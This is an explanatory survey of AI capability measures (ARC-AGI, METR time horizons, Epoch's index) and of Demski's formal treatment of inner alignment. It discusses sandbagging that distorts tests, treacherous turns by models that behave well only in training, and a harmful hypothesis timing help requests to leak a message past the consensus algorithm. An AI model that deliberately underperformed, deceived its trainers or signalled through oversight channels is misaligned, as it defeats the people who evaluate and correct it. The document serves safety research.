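A model may score low because its developers trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. *GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low score on a safety test could also be a sign of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The score could reveal sandbagging if the model held back only on the main task. If it also held back when researchers tested its abilities separately, the two effects could cancel out. According to the commentary, *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers, probably requires a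 different kind of goal-directedness, more closely related to reasoning about means and ends.

A model can show signs of an unintended goal even when its success rate is high. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their mazes. GPT-OSS-20B still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

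A low score for the intended goal and a high score for another is the most suggestive sign that a system is competently pursuing something else, but it isn't conclusive. The optimal policies in CliffWorld produced this pattern when the goal region was large, even though they maximised the reward. The excess optimisation in the small transformers is ambiguous in the same way. A model that produces only 0 and 4 when 2 and 6 are also acceptable may have a different goal, or may just be using two of the acceptable answers. Telling these apart would require making 0 and 4 unavailable or unacceptable and checking whether the model switches to 2 and 6.

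## Capability tests as proxy measures of general intelligence

A goal-directedness score such as the one from Blocksworld deliberately cancels out the model's ability. Testing the claim that misalignment grows with capability requires a measure of that ability, and since nobody can compute universal intelligence, researchers use test scores as proxies. Each score is a weighted average of success over a set of tasks, such as the random programs in the AIQ test. More recent tests mostly use tasks that people can attempt, which makes the results easier to interpret, but they differ in which tasks they include, how they weight them and what units they use.

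### Chollet's definition: efficiency in acquiring skills

Most tests measure skill, or how well a system does a task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can raise it as far as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for the chess computer Deep Blue, because its play reflects the intelligence of the people who built it.

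Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In his formal model, a learner studies a task and then produces a program, which has to handle new situations without any more help from the learner. Each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The tester chooses the range of tasks and the value of each one. The score is an average over those tasks and over the courses of training the learner might go through. A course of training that ends in failure adds nothing to the score.

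The last three terms all refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Each is a fraction of that program's Kolmogorov complexity:

- **Priors** are the share of the program that the learner's initial knowledge supplies.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the learner receives in training. Repeating a lesson adds nothing if the learner has already absorbed it, but counts again if the learner has not.
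- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share still missing when one combines the learner's initial knowledge with the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

Suppose the shortest adequate program takes 1,000 bits. The learner's initial knowledge supplies 200 of them, training provides 300 bits of relevant information, and the generalisation difficulty is 400 bits. With each quantity expressed as a fraction of the program's length, the ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. A slower learner that reaches the same skill from the same starting point, but needs 600 bits of experience, scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5.

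Chollet illustrates generalisation with labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule fails if the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. A program that handles new cases can therefore need more bits than one that only fits the old ones, which Chollet admits may seem to conflict with Occam's razor.

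Chollet's definition, like Legg and Hutter's, is uncomputable, and he offers it as a guide for designing tests. He rejects their single absolute scale for all intelligence. He considers a human frame of reference necessary because tasks relevant to people are the only ones that anyone can currently assess.

Learning efficiency is also different from danger. Suppose two systems are equally good at breaking into computers, but one needed a hundred times as much experience to learn how. Chollet's formula would rank the slower learner far below the other, although both pose the same threat today. Efficiency is more useful for predicting how quickly a system could acquire new abilities.

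### How far the ARC tests embody the definition

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in its original form shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and asks the test-taker to apply the same change to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, the puzzles require only "core knowledge", which people have at birth or acquire very early. This includes small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things act on goals. Leaving out language and culture is meant to put people and machines on an equal footing, so that differences in score reflect learning.

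The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Counting actions gives a rough measure of Chollet's experience term.

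Scores rose quickly in 2026. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% in November. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines.

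That comparison used one harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The score therefore describes the model and its harness together, just as an algorithm has optimisation power only as part of a particular system.

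ARC-AGI-3 measures skill and one kind of experience, but nobody calculates a model's priors or the generalisation difficulty of the games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than such a test assumes should not take it. Language models have trained on vast amounts of text, some of it about games and puzzles, so by that rule their scores cannot be fairly compared with people's. The scores still show that the models can work out unfamiliar games quickly. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and are far simpler than the real world.

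The tests also have no common unit. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and designs new ones as AI catches up. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the second version of its test and 7.78% on the third, so scores can be compared only within a version. Once several models approach 100% on a version, it can no longer rank them.

### Profiles of several abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human psychology rather than a theory of learning. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its checklist covers ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score,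 which favours breadth.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are long out of date, but their scores on the ten abilities show how the weights affect the comparison. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The size of the gap does depend on the weights. GPT-5 would lead by 70% to 0% if only reasoning about new problems counted, while both would score zero if only storing memories counted.

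The checklist also doesn't measure ability above human level. A system that far exceeds any mathematician gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that meets the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the checklist to measure human-level cognition, and they exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how. That know-how may include many of the skills that make a system dangerous.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in Nature in 2026, first rates test questions on 18 scales of what they demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. A language model follows written rubrics to place each question on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if it usually solves questions at level 3 for logical reasoning,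 usually fails those at level 4, and succeeds half the time at 3.5, its ability is 3.5.

Adding a thousand easy questions to an ordinary benchmark raises every model's score, but it should barely change these abilities. The demand ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, and they do so better than predictors based on the question's text alone, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence that the scales capture something beyond the tests used to fit them. However, the meaning of each level depends on how the rubrics are worded, and there is no built-in rule for combining 18 abilities into one number.

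### Time horizons

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. How long the model itself works does not affect the measure.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR applied this to 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program scores each attempt. Typically about four engineers try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had to use an expert's figure instead. Large families of similar tasks get less weight per task. METR's original method then fits a curve for each model:

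ln[p / (1 − p)] = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on tasks that take people t minutes, and a and b are fitted to its results. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). If a is 5 and b is 1, the horizon is 32 minutes. Requiring an 80% chance of success shortens the same model's horizon to about 12 minutes.

The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows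 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon therefore applies to a particular kind of task, and a model with a long horizon for coding may have a much shorter one for work that is hard to check.

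The human times are also a source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would change it. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

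Nguyen and Fithian asked whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. They fitted a flexible curve from human time to difficulty, using the results of 26 models, and their method predicted held-out results better than METR's. The curve is close to straight on a logarithmic scale over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling of the horizon represents less progress in some parts of the range than in others, though they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

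Real work may also differ from the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the published figures. They are estimates from another index, not METR's measurements, so the comparison casts more doubt on the extrapolation than on METR's tests.

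### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a common scale to many benchmarks at once. The research group Epoch AI publishes a measure of this kind as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With s equal to 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88.1%, and one four units above scores 98.2%. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the recorded scores as closely as possible. The benchmarks' weights come from this fit, but choosing which benchmarks to include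 has an effect similar to setting the weights by hand.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests. This solves the problem ARC has when one version replaces another. But the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale and now gives it 150. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index can cover many more benchmarks than time horizons can, but is harder to interpret.

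A high position on the index does not show that a model is good enough for a given job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The objection that capability has no unit

A critic of AI benchmarks can accept that a higher score usually indicates a more capable model, and still deny that equal increases in score on any benchmark represent equal increases in capability. On the Celsius scale, by contrast, a rise of one degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than before. For a benchmark to support the same kind of comparison, its score would have to be proportional to the ability that the test measures, and that ability would have to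 be proportional to what people mean by capability.

The common scale does not guarantee even the first, because its intervals depend on the assumed curve. In the example above, the steps from 50% to 88.1% and from 88.1% to 98.2% are both two units. If the curve followed the normal distribution, another standard choice, the second step would be about a fifth smaller than the first. Both curves rank the models identically. Results from many benchmarks can narrow the choice of curve only on the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. In practice, the usual alternatives leave the broad trend much the same, so the objection matters more for fine comparisons than for the overall picture.

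Benchmark designers can also unintentionally affect the trend, because they write tests to distinguish between the models available at the time. If the assumed curve is wrong, a change in the tests could look like a change in the pace of progress.

Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but those hours may not be proportional to capability. If they were, each doubling of the horizon would be as large a gain as all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling counts as an equal gain, so exponential growth in the horizon becomes linear growth in capability. Both scales fit the same data, so the data alone cannot show whether capability is growing exponentially or linearly.

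*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure measures progress on Epoch's index, so it assumes that a point gained in 2026 is as large as one gained in 2024.

Some measures have a well-defined scale. In a game such as chess, one can rate players so that doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent. This works because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. People don't agree to the same extent on what general capability consists of, so it may be best to talk about particular abilities instead.

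### What a single try conceals

Average scores can also hide how reliable a model is. If a model scores 97% with one try at each question, it might fail at random 3% of the time or always fail on the same 3% of questions. With five tries at each question, the first kind of model would get all five right on only about 86% of questions, while the second would still do so on 97%.

The difference matters for alignment because a deployed model may face similar situations millions of times, and a single harmful action may cause serious damage.

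### Rankings and rates

The statement "misalignment grows with capability" can simply mean that more capable models tend to be more misaligned, which requires only a ranking. Stronger versions, such as the claim that misalignment grows at an increasing rate or appears above a certain level of capability, require a scale.

Suppose three models have time horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, and break a safety rule in 2%, 4% and 6% of tests. The violation rate rises with capability on any scale that keeps the models in this order, but the shape of the rise depends on the scale. The rate rises by a steady one percentage point per doubling of the horizon, but its rise per additional hour slows from about 0.67 points to 0.17.

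| Measure | Tasks and weights | Claims about misalignment that it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet's definition | Any range of tasks, with values chosen by the tester | None directly, because nobody can compute it |
| ARC-AGI-3 score | Unfamiliar games, scored against human action counts | A ranking, within one version and one harness, until models reach the top |
| AGI checklist | Ten human abilities at 10% each | A ranking that holds for any weights if one model is at least as good on every ability |
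| 18 ability scales | Questions rated for their demands | A separate ranking for each ability, and thresholds stated in the rubrics' levels |
| Time horizon | Mostly software tasks, with less weight per task in large families | A ranking, and rates or thresholds stated in human working time for that kind of task |
| Common benchmark scale | Many benchmarks, with fitted difficulties and slopes | A ranking, and rates only if the assumed curve is right |

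Time horizons are the best candidate for a claim about rates, provided the claim refers to human working time and not to capability in general. "Violations rise by one point with each doubling of the time horizon" is definite enough to check. It would still not show that capability causes the violations, because newer models tend to have longer horizons and developers change their alignment training between models.

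A ranking can also fail in the cases that matter most for alignment. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, lowers its score on all these tests. If misaligned models sandbag more often than others, they will rank too low, and misalignment could seem to decline with capability when it actually rises.

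## Demski's attempt to make inner alignment a formal problem

A model that deliberately underperforms can distort any capability test, and one that behaves well only when observed can pass any alignment test. Tests therefore cannot rule out such models, but a mathematical proof about the training process might. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) sets out what that proof would have to show and why the obvious attempts fail. He starts from the premise that a powerful search keeps only the models that score best, and that these may include harmful mesa-optimisers. He wants a proof that the chance of getting one is zero, or at least extremely small.

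### The missing proof

Demski thinks the core of the inner alignment problem is that nobody has such a proof. The 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimisers used stories, such as a comparison with evolution, to make the danger plausible, and many people responded by trying to rule out those stories. One researcher hoped to give a model coarse good tendencies, such as caution or cooperativeness, early in training, before it could learn to deceive. Demski replied that nobody had shown even a coarse connection between the training objective and the goals a model ends up with. Another person thought that only systems trained to pursue goals were at risk, not networks that merely predict text. Demski answered that nobody knows when mesa-optimisers arise, so the absence of one possible cause proves little.

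The researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that people need some positive reason to expect harmful mesa-optimisers, or they would be taking a possibility seriously just because someone had named it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but thought the broadest positive argument was enough: mesa-optimisers are in the search space and would score well, so he saw no reason not to expect them.

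In the prospectus, Demski focuses on models that behave well in training and then competently pursue unwanted goals after deployment. He calls this a *treacherous turn*, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. He sets aside other dangers, such as a model that exploits a hardware flaw to raise its own score.

### Candidate definitions

A proof needs an exact definition of what it rules out, but the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an internal search without specifying what counts as one. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* suggests several alternative definitions. Demski prefers definitions that are "tight", meaning they cover every dangerous case, even if they also cover some harmless ones. A proof that training never produces anything that meets a tight definition would therefore rule out every dangerous case.

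The simplest substitute is to ignore the model's internal workings and count its errors on new cases. This is tight because a treacherous turn is a kind of error, so a strong enough limit on errors would exclude it. But an ordinary limit on the average error rate is not strong enough. If a model errs once in a million decisions and each error costs $1, the average cost per decision is $0.000001. If the model errs only when an error costs $10 million, the average is $10. Demski's second option therefore weights errors by their importance.

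Demski's other two options concern what happens inside the model. One is to treat heavy computation after training as a warning sign, since planning requires computation, and to limit the number of layers or the running time. The other is to look for an explicit representation of a goal. A model that pursues an unintended goal competently in new situations probably needs a compact description of that goal, because it cannot have stored a response to every situation. Demski is unsure whether either definition is tight. The agent structure problem raises the same doubt, since a system might achieve goals reliably without containing anything recognisable as a goal.

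A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* proposed testing the learning algorithm instead of the model. The algorithm would fail if more computing power ever made its models less accurate on new examples from the same source as the training data. If accuracy rose from 90% to 95% and then fell to 93%, the stronger search might have found a model with aims of its own. However, a model that had memorised its training data could cause the same fall, and a model that waited for the right moment to pursue its own aims would pass. The commenter also thought the condition needed to be stricter.

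### Three attempts to exclude harmful models by complexity

Standard machine learning methods can favour simple models. If every harmful mesa-optimiser were more complex than some harmless model that performed equally well, these methods could keep the harmful ones out. Demski considers three measures of complexity.

A harmless model only has to predict the world. A mesa-optimiser also needs a goal and a way to plan, and a deceptive one must model its own training well enough to determine when to stop behaving as intended. It seems that these extra requirements should make its description longer than the harmless model's.

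But a model that predicts human writing already has to represent people who have goals and make plans, and perhaps also the way companies train AI. A mesa-optimiser could reuse those parts, so it might add little complexity. Inserting a short piece of code may even be enough to make any harmless model treacherous. If the code takes 10 bits, a universal prior gives the treacherous version 1/1,024 of the original's weight. The two versions behave identically in training, so more training data doesn't change that ratio. There may also be many treacherous versions, whose weights add up.

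Occam's razor suggests that one of the shortest explanations is correct, but not necessarily the very shortest, so it does not settle the matter either. A prior that predicts well on average can still be unsafe to act on, because its rare errors may occur where they do the most harm.

Evan Hubinger added in the comments that neural networks have their own built-in bias towards some models over others, which may be harmful even if a universal prior is not. A proof about description length might therefore not apply to the systems that companies build. Demski replied that if universal priors turned out to be safe, he would argue for approximating them more directly and giving up neural networks, though he admitted this would be a large sacrifice.

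**Circuit size.** One can also represent a model as a circuit and count its logic gates. For a large task, the smallest circuit is likely to contain a clever algorithm rather than a table of stored answers. Searching through plans takes computation, but look-up tables quickly become enormous. Many sophisticated algorithms need far fewer gates, and much of textbook AI consists of ways to avoid checking every possibility. Hubinger and Kosoy have each proposed cases in which the smallest circuit is harmful, although these depend on the definitions one uses.

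**Levin complexity.** This measure combines the other two ideas. If a program is l bits long and runs for t steps, its Levin complexity is:

l + log₂ t

As in Kosoy's bounded measure, Levin complexity counts only the logarithm of computation time, so a million steps add about as much as 20 stored bits, which still allows a lot of search. Demski therefore considers replacing the logarithm with a faster-growing function f. With f(t) = √t, computing 20 bits instead of storing them reduces the penalty only if it takes fewer than 400 steps. In general, computing n bits reduces the penalty only if it takes fewer than n² steps, so if dangerous reasoning takes at least n³ steps, this penalty seems to exclude it.

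Any system's running time grows at least in proportion to the length of its output. A human brain's total computation grows no faster than that, because the brain has a roughly fixed amount of processing power for each successive output. A penalty on computation that permits useful systems can therefore also permit humanlike intelligence.

The other problem is that a model can spread a harmful computation over time. An AI that controls traffic has to keep running for years, and could do a little of the computation at a time. Under the square-root penalty, a separate program of 10,000 steps gets a penalty of 100 bits. Adding the same 10,000 steps to a program that must run for a million steps anyway raises the penalty by only about 5 bits.

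A time penalty might even make matters worse by favouring models that decide what is worth thinking about, and so have something like values, over models that simply simulate physics. Demski thinks the evidence on this is inconclusive. A commenter added that a penalty that excluded mesa-optimisers might leave only models too weak to compete.

### The consensus algorithm

The consensus algorithm allows harmful models among the candidates but stops any of them from acting alone. In the version that *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes, the system keeps, say, its best 100 hypotheses and gives an answer only when they agree. Otherwise it asks a person and discards the wrong hypotheses. If at least one of the 100 is harmless and always as accurate as the rest, the harmful ones can only agree with it or make the system ask a person.

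Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed a precise version for a system that imitates a person, called the demonstrator. The system keeps a set of likely models of the demonstrator. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any model in the set gives that action. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act. Suppose the set has two models. One expects the demonstrator to turn left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The system turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. If either model gave an action zero probability, the system would never take that action itself.

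A setting called α determines how many models the system considers. It includes a model if that model's current probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and every likelier one. A smaller α includes more models and makes the system more cautious.

In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly fail to match their tastes. The system starts with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation on about three eighths of the steps, so the system asked for help on roughly 4% of those steps.

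#### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove that the system asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, A is the number of possible actions, and w is the probability that the system initially gives to the correct model, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most:

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

They also prove that the correct model always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the system's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, and events extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the system. This last guarantee could limit what a harmful model can do, since a careful human demonstrator almost never causes a catastrophe.

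The guarantees require the correct model to be among the candidates from the start. They also require a suitable α, which is hard to choose because nobody knows w. The authors acknowledge both weaknesses and note that no computer model of a person is likely to be exactly right.

The formula also gives enormous limits. In the restaurant example there are 17 possible actions and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start out equally likely, the correct one stays in the set with a probability of more than 99.999999%, but the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Even without the theorem, the sum could not exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so the theorem does not explain why the system asked so rarely. The authors think tighter limits may be possible.

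#### How often it would have to ask

Cohen presented the paper to alignment researchers in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Paul Christiano replied that if 1,000 hypotheses are equally likely, the wrong ones' errors could occur in a pattern that makes the system ask about 1,000 times. The number of questions would then grow as 1/w, and w, the initial probability of a correct model of a human being, is almost unimaginably small. Cohen thought this pattern unrealistic because most wrong models would make mistakes almost immediately, and the correct one would quickly gain probability.

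Kosoy sketched a better limit on the number of questions for the case where the demonstrator has two options and always responds predictably. Let ε be the maximum total initial probability of the harmful hypotheses, and δ the minimum initial probability of the correct one. The system acts without asking if the hypotheses that predict one option outweigh the others by more than ε, because the harmful ones are too improbable to have changed which option is ahead. It also acts if all the remaining hypotheses predict the same option. The limit is then roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.0001, that is about 20 questions, compared with as many as 10,000 under Christiano's argument.

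Christiano accepted this for predictable demonstrators, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The method's safety therefore depends on how probable harmful models are relative to the correct one, which the complexity arguments had failed to establish.

#### Demski's objections and Cohen's replies

Training 100 networks would take about 100 times as much compute as training one. If each had an independent 10% chance of being safe, 44 networks would give a 99% chance that at least one was. But Demski expects networks trained by the same method to have the same flaws, in which case the chance might stay near 10% however many were trained. Cohen answered that any learning method has to consider many hypotheses to find a good one, so a system could keep the other good ones too. Demski pointed out that gradient descent adjusts a single hypothesis, so it has no others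 to keep.

Demski also doubts that a harmless hypothesis would always remain among the best. He imagines a system that imitates a woman called Sally. A harmless hypothesis happens to be right about her opinions on flowers, and a harmful one about her opinions on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, the harmless hypothesis may no longer be among the best. Cohen replied that harmful and harmless hypotheses should be equally prone to such gaps, so their relative probability is still what matters.

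Demski's main worry is that a harmful hypothesis can, by disagreeing, control when the system asks for help. It could trigger a question at a moment when asking causes damage, or use the timing to send a message. There is no known computable limit on how long the system might keep needing help, so developers cannot just keep it in a safe place until it has finished learning.

Cohen thinks that a hypothesis that disagrees and is wrong will lose its place, so it gets about one chance. The timing of one question among a million steps carries around 20 bits, and Cohen doubts that anyone could cause a catastrophe with so little information. Demski assumes that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any channel. They disagree partly about standards, since Cohen is estimating how likely an attack is and Demski wants a design that does not depend on such estimates.

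Cohen and Hutter (2025) go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rejecting six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction, including the argument from deceptive mesa-optimisers. Even if they are right, their conclusion applies only to faithful imitators, which do roughly what a person would do. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train systems that outperform people.

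### Harris's definitions for gradient descent

In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Edouard Harris mentioned his 2020 attempt to separate capability from alignment in one simple setting. His definitions treat the person who trains a neural network as the base optimiser and gradient descent itself as the mesa-optimiser. The person wants a low loss, L. Gradient descent stops when the loss no longer slopes in any direction, so Harris took its real objective to be minimising G, the total size of the slopes.

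The capability of an optimiser is the average change in its objective since the start, over an infinitely long run:

C = lim (1/T) Σ [L(t) − L(0)]

The sum runs over the first T training steps, and T goes to infinity in the limit. Gradient descent's capability has the same formula with G in place of L. Gradient descent's alignment with the person is the person's capability divided by gradient descent's capability.

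Suppose the loss starts at 5 and settles at 2, while G falls from 10 to 0. The person's capability is −3 and gradient descent's is −10, where negative numbers mean improvement. The alignment is therefore 0.3. In another run with the same starting values, gradient descent gets stuck where the loss is 4. It again reduces G to 0, so it is just as capable, but its alignment is 0.1. On these definitions, enlarging a network can make gradient descent better aligned without necessarily making it more capable, since the places where it stops then tend to have a lower loss.

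The alignment score has no natural unit, as Harris acknowledged. Minimising 2G is the same goal as minimising G, but using 2G in the formula would halve the score. The score also depends heavily on where training starts. If training starts near the top of a hill, where G is only 0.1, the same fall in loss from 5 to 2 gives an alignment of 30. Gradient descent cannot simply be minimising the slopes, because they grow at first as it leaves the hilltop. Harris later acknowledged that this form of the mesa-objective was wrong, and by 2021 disagreed with about a fifth of the original post.

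Another limitation is that an average over an infinite run ignores temporary harm. Harris's example is a system that maximises human happiness but removes people's brains before it learns that they object, then gives them new bodies. The definitions also describe how well a training method serves its user, whereas Demski is concerned with the goals of the trained model.

### Detecting mesa-optimisers by their resemblance to an ideal agent

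Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes to detect mesa-optimisers by how closely their objectives resemble an ideal agent's. The ideal comes from active inference, the theory that living things survive by avoiding surprise, either by correcting their beliefs or by changing the world to fit them. Kapelko's ideal agent has two main drives, curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity leads it to situations it predicts badly, so it can learn from them. Empowerment is how much information its actions carry about its future state. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different places has 2 bits of empowerment, and it would have none if they all led to the same place.

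To compare a system with this ideal, one expresses both objectives as reward functions and removes differences, such as scale, that do not affect which policy is best. The distance between the results indicates how agentic the system is. Kapelko supports the choice of drives by arguing that six familiar instrumental goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, all fit curiosity or empowerment.

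Kapelko also estimates how rare agentic objectives are. If an objective assigns n values between 0 and M, and each must lie within ε of the ideal, the share of objectives that qualify is about (2ε/M)ⁿ. With 20 values and an ε of 5% of M, that is one in 10²⁰. Kapelko nevertheless expects training to find such objectives often, because they are smooth and easy to optimise. Demski likewise argues that a search can return something very rare. But even if an objective is easy to optimise, a network trained on a different objective may not adopt it.

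Kapelko reports no experiments and concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". Applying it to a trained model would require knowing the model's reward function, which its behaviour may not reveal. Even then, resembling an ideal agent is not the same as being misaligned. A misaligned maze agent that seeks red things without any curiosity could be far from the ideal, and a harmless program built to explore could be close to it.

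### Ordinary errors and disputed categories

According to a commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, machine learning researchers who first hear about inner alignment often take it for the familiar problem of distribution shift, in which a model makes mistakes because it meets situations unlike those in its training data. On this view, the maze agent that seeks red things has just learned the wrong pattern, and the usual remedies apply, such as more varied mazes or a system that asks when it is uncertain.

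Demski accepts much of this, since his first candidate definition is generalisation accuracy. Existing theory could therefore help, but most of it limits only the average error, which can stay low even if a single treacherous turn does great damage. Unlike ordinary errors, a mesa-optimiser's may be timed to do the most damage, and the commenter suggested that even a tiny difference between training and deployment might trigger them.

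Another commenter compared the problem to training a lion as a sheepdog. The shepherd punishes the lion for trying to eat sheep. The lion may learn to protect them, or it may learn to avoid punishment and eventually eat the shepherd. The commenter would rather change the rewards or surroundings than build a lion that cannot think of eating the shepherd. Demski replied that the shepherd could also give feedback on imagined situations, but that a deceptive lion might behave differently in those situations than in real ones. Developers may therefore need to give feedback on how a system thinks as well as on what it does.

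Wentworth objects to what Demski counts as inner alignment. Suppose a model has to predict what a villain, Dr Nefarious, will do, and he chooses his actions to manipulate anyone who relies on the prediction. The prediction is useless unless it is accurate, but an accurate one gives him influence. Even the best possible predictor has this problem, so Wentworth blames the objective and classes the problem as a failure of outer alignment. He also argues that an objective means nothing apart from the training data and the prior. For example, swapping "true" and "false" throughout the data has the same effect as swapping them in the objective. If the objective, data and prior together captured what people want, the best-scoring model would be aligned. The only inner problem left would be a harmful model that exploits an imperfect search.

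Demski answers that a problem can be both inner and outer. He adds that developers never have a complete objective. They want accuracy on future cases, which they cannot measure, so they use past data, add penalties for complexity, and sometimes stop training while the score is still improving. Harmful models can arise from how training fills the gaps in the objective. Demski and Wentworth agree that someone has to deal with harmful models in the prior. Under Wentworth's classification, a proof would have to start by saying what a good prior is, but the proof would still be needed.

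### Do formal models have to come first?

Ngo also questioned the emphasis on mathematics, arguing that formal methods would not help much with writing a country's constitution or predicting how a particular person will behave, and may not help much with trained networks either. Ngo thought that the less people know about mesa-optimisation, the more they should work on qualitative understanding, because quantitative work has to build on it. Demski agreed in principle and noted that his own attempts at formal work had exposed questions that informal work could help to answer. But he opposed informal work that only tries to block particular stories about how things go wrong.

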